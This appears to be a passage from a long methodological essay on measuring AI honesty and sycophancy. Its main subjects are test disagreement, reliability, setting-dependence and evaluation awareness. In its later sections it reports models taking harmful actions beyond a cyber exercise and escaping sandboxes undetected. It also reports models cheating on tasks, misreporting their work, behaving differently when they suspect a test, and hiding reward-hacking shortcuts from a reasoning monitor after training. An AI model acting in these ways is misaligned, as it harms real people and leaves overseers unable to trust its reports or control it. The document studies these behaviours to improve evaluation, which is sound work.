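Asking a model about shutdown, grading its arguments and interrupting its work could each put the same models in a different order. Tests of honesty and sycophancy already disagree like this. Suppose that testers give two honesty tests to the same 20 models, and the scores correlate only 0.30. At least six things could explain such a weak correlation, and each has its own check:

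| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | By chance, the 20 models are unusual | Add models and see whether the correlation rises |
| Low reliability | Each test gives a different ranking when repeated | Correlate two halves of each test, then correct for the noise |
| An influence quantity | One test is multiple-choice and the other uses free text | Put the same questions in both formats and see whether the format moves the scores |
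| Different measurands under one name | Only one test counts evasions as honest | Score the same answers under both definitions |
| A construct with several dimensions | Resisting pressure and admitting ignorance are related but distinct | Add tests of each and see whether they form clusters that still correlate |
| No common property | The tests share only the word "honesty" | Train a model to do better on one test and see whether it improves on the other |

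Two tests can disagree for several reasons at once. Checking for noise takes the least effort, so it makes sense to do that before drawing conclusions about the construct.

### How much can noise explain?

With only 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.30 runs from about −0.16 to 0.66, so the tests could be unrelated or could agree fairly well. With 53 models, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.53.

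Noise in the scores themselves pulls the correlation towards zero however many models there are. If the errors on the two tests are independent of each other and of what the tests measure, they increase the spread of each set of scores but leave the covariance unchanged. The correlation between error-free scores is therefore

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

where $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.30 rises only to 0.30/√0.56, or about 0.40. If these tests measured exactly the same thing, they would correlate about 0.75. Noise alone could reduce perfect agreement to 0.30 only if both reliabilities were around 0.3.

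The correction also depends on how testers estimate reliability. Rerunning the same questions captures the randomness in a model's answers, but not the chance variation from which questions were chosen for the test. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on evaluation statistics, therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST recommends considering mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. None of the benchmarks tested honesty, but the method would also work for honest/dishonest verdicts.

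Suppose a model answers honestly 80% of the time on a test of 100 questions, each asked ten times. If it always lies on the same 20 questions, the reruns add no information, and the standard error of its honesty rate on similar questions is 4 percentage points. If it instead has an 80% chance of answering honestly each time it is asked a question, the standard error is about 1.3 points. A score of 86% on a second test of the same kind could easily be luck in the first case, but would be a real disagreement in the second.

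### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a way to separate the effect of a trait from the effect of the method used to measure it. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put the correlations between all the measurements in a "multitrait-multimethod matrix".

Here is an invented one for honesty and sycophancy. One test of each trait is multiple-choice, and the other uses free-text answers graded by an LLM judge. Sycophancy scores are reversed so that a high score is good on every test. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

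| | Honesty, multiple-choice | Sycophancy, multiple-choice | Honesty, LLM judge | Sycophancy, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, multiple-choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Sycophancy, multiple-choice | 0.55 | (0.85) | | |
| Honesty, LLM judge | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.70) | |
| Sycophancy, LLM judge | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | (0.75) |

The two honesty tests correlate at 0.30 and the two sycophancy tests at 0.35. Both figures are higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method (0.15 and 0.20), so the traits seem to affect the scores somewhat. However, honesty and sycophancy correlate at 0.55 when both tests are multiple-choice and at 0.60 when an LLM judge grades both. Campbell and Fiske's criteria, which *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) applies to ergonomic assessments, require tests of the same trait to correlate more strongly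 than tests of different traits that use the same method. If honesty and sycophancy were closely related, they would also correlate strongly across methods, and they don't. The format therefore affects a model's rank more than either trait does, which the correlation between the two honesty tests could not have shown on its own.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the matrix to personality questionnaires, with a stricter rule. A same-trait correlation had to exceed the different-trait correlations in its row and column by more than 0.40 on average. For honesty in the invented matrix, the margin is only 0.30 − 0.175, or about 0.13. But both methods in that paper were questionnaires, so a habit of answering towards one end of the scale could affect both. Meyer and colleagues later found this habit in many models. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using different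 languages as methods, for example asking a model about the same Bengali idiom in English and in Bengali.

### One label, different measurands

Comparing the definitions behind two tests takes little effort if both tests have definitions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) provided some evidence of validity, 35.2% included a comparison to similar benchmarks, and 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, but most benchmark creators clearly don't check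 whether their results match those of similar tests.

Tim Duffy did make such a comparison within a single benchmark. Syco-bench has four parts:

- *Picking Sides* tests how much a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument.
- *Mirroring* tests how much its position shifts towards the user's.
- *Attribution Bias* tests how much it favours an idea because the user had it.
- *Delusion Acceptance* tests how far it plays along with delusional statements.

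The models differed substantially on each part, but the relationships between the parts were "generally weak". Duffy suggests that each part may capture a fairly independent aspect of sycophancy, or that some parts may not fit the concept well. To decide between these explanations, we would need to measure the reliability of each part and test a second version of each in another format.

*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) argues that apparent sycophancy may be a cascade of other biases. Its prompts present two answers to a factual question as a bet, either between the user and a friend or between two of the user's friends. When the user isn't betting, a preference for one side can't be deference to the user. Adding the same control to Picking Sides could show how much of a score comes from something other than deference to the user, such as a preference for whichever side the prompt mentions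 last.

*SycEval* ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. Ye and colleagues are probably right that the two benchmarks measure different behaviours, but the benchmarks' definitions are better evidence for this than their rankings. The disagreement in rankings is weaker evidence than it seems because *SycEval* tested only three models, with rates from 56.71% to 62.47%. If two tests ranked three models at random, the most sycophantic model on one would have a one-in-three chance of being the least sycophantic on the other. The benchmarks also tested different versions of Gemini. *SycEval* tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while ELEPHANT measured a low rate of siding with both parties to a dispute in Gemini 1.5 Flash.

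### Capability as a hidden cause

Two tests may also agree or disagree because something else, such as general capability, affects both. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 26 chat models' results on knowledge, reasoning and maths benchmarks into a capability score, using the weighting that captured the most variation between the models (70.8%). They then calculated the score's rank correlation with various safety benchmarks. The correlation with TruthfulQA was 0.81, about the same as that between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. The correlation with resistance to sycophancy was −0.67, so the more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

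These two results put limits on a third. If two tests correlate $a$ and $b$ with capability, their correlation with each other must lie in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If both correlations with capability cover the same models, the correlation between TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test is between about −0.98 and −0.11. The two tests must then have ranked these models in partly opposite orders, although each counts as a test of honesty under some definition. They could still measure a shared trait, because the opposite effects of capability on their scores could hide it.

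*Safetywashing* also has a clear case of different measurands under one name. Researchers use both the Brier score and RMS calibration error to assess calibration. Across chat models answering the same benchmark, good calibration by the Brier score correlated 0.96 with accuracy, while good calibration by RMS calibration error correlated only 0.20. The Brier score's formula explains the difference without further data, because it rewards knowledge as well as calibration. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time is as well calibrated as one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, but under the payment rule described earlier the first would earn 0.91 and the second 0.76.

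Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, deals with the related problem of model size. It uses results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from a reasoning benchmark. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. An ordinary factor model, which looks for latent variables behind the scores, mostly rediscovered size. Models that predict performance from size have the opposite weakness, because they ignore measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches. With only one capability η, the combined model would be

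$$\eta_i = w \log n_i + \zeta_i, \qquad x_{ij} = \lambda_j \eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of parameters in model $i$ and $x_{ij}$ is its score on task $j$. Size influences the capability without fully determining it, and each score reflects the capability with some error. The combined model fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model did, and its estimates were better at predicting results on tasks left out of the analysis than those of the size-based approach. Honesty research needs the same step. Larger models tended to score lower on MASK, so an "honesty factor" extracted without it could turn out to be mostly size in reverse.

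### Format as a hidden cause

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one and four whose rankings depended on how well models followed the answer format, and grouped the rest by concept. The average correlation between tests of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, was 0.29 higher than between tests of the same safety concept, such as refusal, bias or privacy. Among models released since October 2024 the gap was 0.38, so older models don't explain it.

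Honesty was not one of the concepts Desai and colleagues used. They put TruthfulQA under knowledge, and grouped a sycophancy benchmark with a test of hazardous knowledge under "unsafe behavior." Tests in such a mixed group could easily disagree even if none of them were faulty, and Desai and colleagues don't treat low agreement as proof of poor construction.

They also analysed individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one item response model with a single trait and another with a separate trait for each benchmark, then compared how well the two models predicted held-out answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate traits improved the predictions by 0.012 for tests of the same capability and 0.032 for tests of the same safety concept. The largest improvement, 0.062, came when one test scored refusal of harmful requests and the other scored willingness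 to answer harmless ones. Models that did well on one of these tended to do badly on the other (average correlation −0.42). A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first kind of test, just as a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on "Are you sure?" tests.

The clearest evidence that the test method affects scores comes from real tests of bias, which show the same pattern as the invented matrix. A benchmark's separate scores for gender bias and racial bias agreed much more closely than the gender bias scores from two different benchmarks. On average, correlations within a benchmark were 0.72 higher than correlations between benchmarks for the same kind of bias.

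Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests would correlate. Pairs correlated more strongly when both tests used an LLM judge or neither did (a coefficient of 0.53), but knowing whether they shared a concept did not help the prediction (−0.06). However, all the judge-graded tests were refusal tests, and all but one of the refusal tests used a judge, so the regression can do little to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, did group with the other multiple-choice tests, but it is only one test. Campbell and Fiske's design avoids this problem by measuring every trait with every method.

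### Few models, many of them related

The 53 models belong to 31 families, and models in a family often share training data and methods. Suppose that a study covers $n$ models in families of $m$, and that the scores of models in the same family correlate $\rho_x$ on one test and $\rho_y$ on the other. For judging whether the tests are related, the study is worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}$$

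independent models. With 50 models in families of five and correlations of 0.6 on both tests, that is 50/2.44, or about 20. The confidence interval for a correlation of 0.30 is then again about −0.16 to 0.66. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their intervals. Public leaderboards can cover thousands of models, but many of these are retrained versions of the same few base models.

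A narrow range of scores also weakens correlations. Suppose that two tests correlate $r$ across all models, and that a study includes only models whose spread on one test is a fraction $u$ of the full spread. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the expected correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.70 between two tests falls to about 0.31 when the models' scores are spread a third as widely, even though the tests haven't changed. MASK can no longer separate the best models, so another honesty test may rank them differently for that reason alone. Including weaker models restores the range, but it also lets differences in size and capability influence the correlation again.

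### What disagreement rules out

If a weak correlation remains after these checks, it counts against the reflective interpretation, in which one trait causes all the scores, but it seldom refutes that interpretation. When two tests have only a single trait in common, their corrected correlation is the product of their loadings on that trait. If the correlation is 0.40, both loadings could be about 0.63, in which case the trait accounts for only 40% of the reliable variation in each test. Alternatively, one test could be a good measure of the trait, with a loading of 0.9, and the other a poor one, with a loading of 0.44.

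A third test can show which is the case, again provided that the tests share nothing except the trait. If it correlates 0.60 with the first test and 0.30 with the second after correction, the first test's loading is

$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{0.30}} \approx 0.89$$

The first test is then a good measure of whatever trait they share, and the second is a poor one. If the property has several dimensions, we would expect moderate correlations between clusters of items. Rehani and colleagues found correlations of 0.27 to 0.62 between their three factors of perceived sycophancy, although their instructions to the chatbots may have produced part of this.

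Disagreement between tests doesn't count against a formative index, because the parts of such an index don't need to correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition, such as heart rate and muscle tone. A baby with a weak pulse needs attention however good its muscle tone is. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined their subject as a composite. But anyone who publishes an honesty index still has to show that the total predicts something people care about, such as how often the model misleads users.

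A score made for one purpose can also be useful even when it disagrees with another test. How often a pharmacy's assistant admits that it doesn't know a dose need not correlate with how often the same model lies in press statements. As long as the score predicts what the assistant does in the pharmacy, the pharmacy can use it without claiming anything about the model's honesty elsewhere.

### When tests share an error

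Strong agreement can also mislead. If two tests each correlate at 0.7 with model size and have nothing else in common, their scores will still correlate at 0.49. Two honesty tests that both count evasions as honest will both give evasive models high honesty scores.

LLM judges are another possible source of shared errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) relied mainly on human ratings of behaviour, because LLM judges may have correlated biases. It also kept LLM judges from rating models made by the same company. When Desai and colleagues regraded four of their benchmarks with a different judge, their main results barely changed. Both judges may have been accurate, or both may have made the same mistakes.

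Agreement is more convincing when the tests are unlikely to fail in the same way. MASK's official score favours a model that evades questions. For a second test, researchers could ask coding agents whether their programs passed all the checks, compare the replies with the log, and count only a correct report as honest. If the same models came top on both tests, evasion couldn't explain the agreement.

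## Does the property stay the same when the prompt or the setting changes?

Comparing a model's MASK score with its record as a coding agent requires first checking that both describe the same system. MASK tests a model in a chat, with a system prompt written for the test. A coding agent is the model plus different instructions, a set of tools and the software that runs its commands. The agent could therefore be more honest than the chat model without either test being wrong.

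### What the score belongs to

At least four things could be the bearer of a property such as honesty:

| Bearer | What the tester holds fixed | What can still change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The trained numbers inside the model | System prompt, role, tools, conversation |
| The weights with a system prompt | The standing instructions as well | The user's messages, the length of the conversation |
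| A persona | A character the model plays, such as the default assistant | How firmly the model stays in character |
| The deployed product | Filters, tools and monitoring as well | The mix of users, unannounced updates |

Suppose that a model with the same weights answers honestly 95% of the time under a bank's system prompt and 55% of the time under a sales company's. Each company's assistant has its own honesty rate, but giving a single figure for the weights requires a rule for combining the two rates or choosing between them. The plain average is 75%, and the worst case is 55%. If nine in ten conversations take place at the bank, the average weighted by conversations is 91%. All three figures are legitimate, but they measure different quantities, so a report should state which one is its measurand.

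Published results often describe a system that customers don't use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on generally released models such as Fable 5. The 21% rate therefore applies to the weights running in AISI's test software. Filters could give a product with the same weights a much lower rate. A company choosing an assistant needs the product's rate, while someone worried about thieves copying the weights needs the rate without those safeguards.

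Deciding how to count refusals raises a similar problem. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on later AISI tests, gives results for a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2, again with safeguards off. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes (closed-off test environments), 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, which is a measure of its ability. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs, a figure closer to a measure of its disposition.

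### One situation in eight wordings

Even with the bearer fixed, the user's wording can change the result. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) measured how much wording changes sycophancy. They used three datasets from the ELEPHANT benchmark: 3,027 requests for advice, 3,777 statements with unsupported assumptions, and Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They gave nine open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.3 70B, eight versions of each item. One version is neutral, and one instructs the model to judge independently. Each of the other six adds a line in which the user sounds confident, hedges, asks for reassurance, claims that others agree, expresses distress or offers a counter-framing.

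Every answer is labelled 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't. The Sycophancy Prompt Sensitivity Score (SPSS) of an item is the share of pairs of versions whose labels differ. If $k$ of the eight answers are sycophantic, that comes to

$$\text{SPSS} = \frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

A model scores 0 on an item if it flatters the user in all eight versions or in none. One exception among the eight gives 0.25, and an even split gives 0.57, the highest possible score. The model's overall SPSS is the average over all items. SPSS measures how much the model's behavior changes between versions, so it has to be read alongside the rate of sycophancy under the neutral prompt. The models were generally more sycophantic on the advice and the Reddit posts, but several changed their answers more on the statements.

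Requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often raised sycophancy, while the counter-framing and the instruction to judge independently tended to lower it. This consistent direction is important evidence that wording has an effect, because the SPSS alone can't separate that effect from randomness. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would have an expected SPSS of 0.5. Grading errors also inflate the score. The LLM judge that graded the advice agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 500 answers. If the other 13.6% were random errors, a perfectly steady model would score about 0.24 (2 × 0.136 × 0.864) instead of 0. Running the neutral version eight times would give a baseline for comparison.

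Huang and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals by redrawing the statements at random 1,000 times. Each statement's score must lie between 0 and 0.57, so with 3,777 statements the interval can't extend more than about 0.01 either side of a model's SPSS. But the interval accounts only for the choice of statements, and using eight other wordings could shift the score much further.

Some of the variation isn't a fault, either. A model that flatters in seven versions and stops when told to judge independently scores 0.25, even though it stopped because it was following an instruction. A user who says that everyone agrees has also given the model weak evidence. Huang and colleagues want a model to adapt its tone but keep its core judgement when the facts are unchanged. That standard is sound when the cue is the user's distress, because distress has no bearing on who was right in a quarrel.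 For the other cues, someone has to decide whether the wording is an influence quantity or part of the question.

### Asking a model about itself

Asking a model what it tends to do would take much less work than testing it in every wording. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) studied when such self-reports predict behaviour. They tested 11 frontier models on four tasks, which covered sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias among other things, and used two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five, which are broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The other followed the Theory of Planned Behavior and measured the intention to perform one particular action, which might be correcting a user who gets a fact wrong.

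When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific intentions that models reported predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, at least on tasks where the model chooses what to do. Big Five trait scores had almost no correlation with behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, the predictions failed for most models. They were among the worst for sycophancy, held up best for implicit bias, and held up partly for honesty.

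A likely explanation is that, in a shared conversation, the model's questionnaire answers are part of the prompt when it acts. Once it has written that it will correct the user, it is more likely to do so. The questionnaire then helps produce the behaviour it was supposed to predict, much as a voltmeter that draws current changes the voltage it is measuring. The partial result for honesty is a modest sign that some of a model's honesty carries over between conversations, but there is no such sign for sycophancy.

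Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models personas. This made the models' self-descriptions more distinct and more consistent across conversations, but didn't make their behaviour match those descriptions. A company that gives its assistant a frank personality may therefore get one that consistently describes itself as frank but still flatters customers.

A model's words and conduct can also differ when the stakes are much higher. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the AISI incident in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

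### Tests calibrated on people

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) argues against giving models personality and intelligence tests made for people. It compares this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose the items of such a test based on how people's answers vary, and they estimate each item's loading on the trait from a sample of people. The loadings may not be the same for models. If an item has a loading of 0.8 among people and 0 among models, a high score on it is evidence of the trait in a person but not in a model. The same problem can occur between groups of people. If sixth-graders sit a university maths exam, the differences in their scores may mostly reflect who can cheat with a phone without being caught.

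A model's resemblance to the average person on a personality questionnaire proves little, because a model can score near the human average by giving the same answer to every item. On one Big Five questionnaire, people's averages run from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. About half the items are reverse-scored, so a model that always gives the same answer scores about 3.

Results from 2026 support much of this argument. Meyer and colleagues found that most of the variation between models came from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, as we would expect if the argument is right. The near-zero correlations for the Big Five seem to support it too, but those traits predict specific actions weakly even in people, so the fault may lie in the questionnaire and not in its transfer to models. The success of specific intentions counts against a blanket ban on human tests, since psychologists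 developed that framework for people as well. That success is only partial, because a person's stated intentions are useful to a researcher mainly when they last beyond the interview. Sühr and colleagues also allow for recalibrating existing tests on models instead of building new ones, and the evidence fits that milder position best.

Most tests of honesty and shutdown were made for models, but they can have the same problem when used on a newer generation of models. A MASK prompt that put pressure on the models it was originally tested on may put none on a newer model that recognises it as a test.

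### When the model suspects a test

The pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Suppose that a model with that rate of suspicion misbehaves in 1% of test runs. Write $r_s$ for its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test and $r_u$ for its rate when it doesn't. Then

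$$0.01 = 0.96\,r_s + 0.04\,r_u$$

The test result is compatible with $r_s$ being zero and $r_u$ being 25%, with both rates being 1%, and with everything in between. If the model had suspected a test in only half the runs, $r_u$ could be at most 2%. Looking only at the runs without suspicion doesn't help much, because a test of 500 runs would include only about 20 of them. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 20, $r_u$ could be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit).

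So a high rate of suspicion makes the model's behavior in ordinary use harder to predict, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves worse there. Considering that a situation might be a test also differs from believing it, and a model may have the thought without acting on it. If a model suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, its test results may carry over quite well. We therefore can't tell how well the model distinguishes the two settings without comparing the 96% with how often it suspects a test when talking to real users. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested that ability directly in four earlier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In their simulation of research work inside an AI company, the models couldn't reliably tell the test transcripts from real ones.

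To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, researchers have to vary only that suspicion. One such experiment, summarised in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, edited the written reasoning of models trained not to act covertly. Removing signs that the model had recognised a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

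A cruder method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, in which case the drop doesn't show what the model does when it infers on its own that it is being tested. Still, the rate fell by 27 points in one version and 4 in the version before it, so a single correction for evaluation awareness is unlikely to work across models, and testers would have to estimate the effect separately for each one.

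Developers seldom publish such an estimate. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. According to cheema, the company said little or nothing about whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The effect on behavior matters more than the frequency, because a model that always suspected a test but never acted on the suspicion would cause testers no difficulty.

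A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes bad results harder to interpret. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, so a developer might dismiss the attacks as an artefact of testing. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications for this belief were invalid, and recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence. They are right, because a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated could make the same mistake outside a test.

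### Training on an indicator

A tester who disturbs a measurement can at least repeat it in another way. The damage lasts longer when a developer trains a model on the indicator itself. Suppose that a developer can't see directly how many shortcuts a model takes, such as rigging a check instead of solving the problem, but can see the ones it mentions in its written reasoning. If it takes $H$ shortcuts and mentions a share $v$ of them, the developer sees

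$$I = H \times v$$

As long as $v$ stays roughly constant, $I$ rises and falls with $H$ and is a good indicator of it. If training penalizes $I$, the model can reduce $I$ by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. Mentioning fewer may well be easier to learn, because the model still gets its reward for the shortcut.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a training run at Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's safety report, which adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The passage also describes a comparable run without the penalty on visible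 reasoning, where mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the probable cause. The run with the penalty was small and wasn't part of any production model.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also increased by 26%. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which were unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, about 46 of which were unmentioned. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have recorded a 61% improvement while the behaviour got worse. The number of openly mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, from 89 to 80, so two indicators that sound almost the same can change by very different amounts.

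The same could happen to any of the scores for honesty and sycophancy. Training on MASK's official score would reward evasion as much as truthful answers, and training on "Are you sure?" tests would reward stubbornness. A test can also become a worse measure of the property in less obvious ways. peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet Fable 5.2 seemed to misreport its work and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. Nothing shows that Anthropic trained it on such tasks, but anyone who relied on them alone would have overestimated the improvement.

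### An unstable trait or a stable function

These results could mean that models have no settled honesty or sycophancy, only behaviour that shifts with every change of wording. They could also mean that the property is a stable function from settings to behaviour, with different values in different settings. Solubility works this way. More than twice as much sugar dissolves in water at 100 °C as at 20 °C, and chemists still treat solubility as a stable property, publishing its values as a curve against temperature.

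The score of model $m$ in setting $s$ can be split into parts:

$$x_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} + \varepsilon_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's general tendency, $\beta_s$ is the effect of the setting on all models, $\gamma_{ms}$ is the model's particular response to that setting, and $\varepsilon_{ms}$ is noise. Models can still be compared when $\beta$ is large, because it shifts them all equally, but a large $\gamma$ can make their order depend on the setting. For example, Fable 5 fell from first place to fifth in a shutdown test without the signature check.

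In peralice's figures, Fable 5.2 cheats less than the other Fable version with or without the added line, but the line changes the size of the gap. The gap is 23 points without the line and 46 with it, or 34.5 on average, because the line lowers Fable 5.2's rate by 23 points more than the other version's. Averaged over both versions, the line lowers cheating by 15.5 points.

There is also some evidence for a general tendency. *Why do models task game* reports that, across many models, those that cheat more in agent tasks also more often make up answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a software tool that doesn't exist. These settings are very different, so something seems to carry over between them, perhaps a trait in each model or the priorities of the companies that trained them.

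On balance, the second reading fits better. Wording affected the sycophancy tests in a consistent direction, which pure instability wouldn't produce. Most of the puzzling changes also came with an identifiable difference: a separate conversation, a line about a benchmark, or a missing safeguard. The change in Google's training run fits too, because training altered the weights, so the later measurements were of a different model with a different function.

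But the second reading is also too easy to accept, because any table of scores can be written as a function of something. The reading becomes a claim about the model only if the function predicts results in settings that weren't used to estimate it. A tester could estimate a model's sycophancy from seven of the eight wordings and try to predict the eighth, but none of these studies has done this. The number of settings also grows quickly, since eight wordings, three roles, five conversation lengths and two levels of suspicion already make 240 combinations. At 1,000 answers each, a test would need 240,000 answers, which is practical for short chats but not for tasks that take an agent a day.

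A tester can set the wording and the role but can only estimate whether the model suspects it is being tested. This suspicion also leaves a gap in the curve for serious temptations that the model believes are real, which is where developers most need a value.

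## How could honesty or corrigibility be defined tightly enough to measure?

A tester can define honesty for one chosen setting and leave the others unmeasured, since nobody can measure a model's honesty in every possible setting. How hard that is depends partly on the kind of system. In *Framing Issues of Measurement in AI*, Mari (2026) sorts learning systems into three classes. Traditional classifiers, such as spam filters, have a well-defined measurand, because every message has a correct label and testers can count the errors. For systems that give single answers, such as translators, the measurand is "not so well defined", because competent judges can disagree about which translation is better. Conversational systems share this problem, and the quality of their answers also depends on the earlier conversation, so Mari describes evaluating them as "unsolved, very hard".

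Mari discusses the quality of a system's behaviour in general, but some narrower questions are easier. If a customer asks a chatbot whether the manufacturer has recalled a heater, people can agree on whether the reply is true. Much of the difficulty comes from words like "quality" and "honesty", which cover many such questions at once.

### Loose concepts

Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, divide measurement into three steps. Researchers characterise a concept by deciding what belongs to it, represent it with categories, numbers or a table, and write procedures for assigning values. Each step has to fit the others. On the Hamilton scale for depression, for example, insomnia can add up to 6 points and fidgeting up to 4, while attempted suicide adds 4. A drug could therefore lower patients' scores just by making them sleep better and fidget less, so the scale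 represents the severity of depression poorly.

Bradburn and colleagues distinguish pinpoint concepts from Ballung concepts, which are named after a German word for a congested urban area. Pinpoint concepts, such as age, have exact boundaries. Ballung concepts, such as poverty and health, group together cases that resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. Concepts like honesty that grew out of everyday life and carry moral weight tend to be Ballung concepts, while lying is closer to a pinpoint concept.

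Researchers have three common ways to represent a Ballung concept, each with a cost:

| Method | Applied to honesty | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one precise part | The rate at which a model contradicts its beliefs under pressure | The result doesn't carry over to other senses of the word |
| Report a table of parts | Separate rates for lies, misleading omissions and unfounded claims | Often nobody can say which of two models is more honest |
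| Combine the parts into an index | A weighted average of those rates | The weights may be arbitrary, or chosen to get a desired result |

An index can also hide where a change came from. Bradburn and colleagues describe a diabetes trial in which strict blood sugar control reduced a combined outcome by 12%. The outcome included sudden death, heart attack and stroke, but most of the improvement came from fewer referrals for laser treatment of the eye.

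A table avoids this, and Bradburn and colleagues don't consider its incomplete ranking a fault. In their view, if several European countries have mixed results across health indicators, there is no fact about which population is healthier. The same may be true of two models if one lies less and the other leaves out less. Honesty could still turn out to be a pinpoint concept, as temperature did, but nobody has found regularities for it comparable to fixed melting points.

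### Starting from the claim

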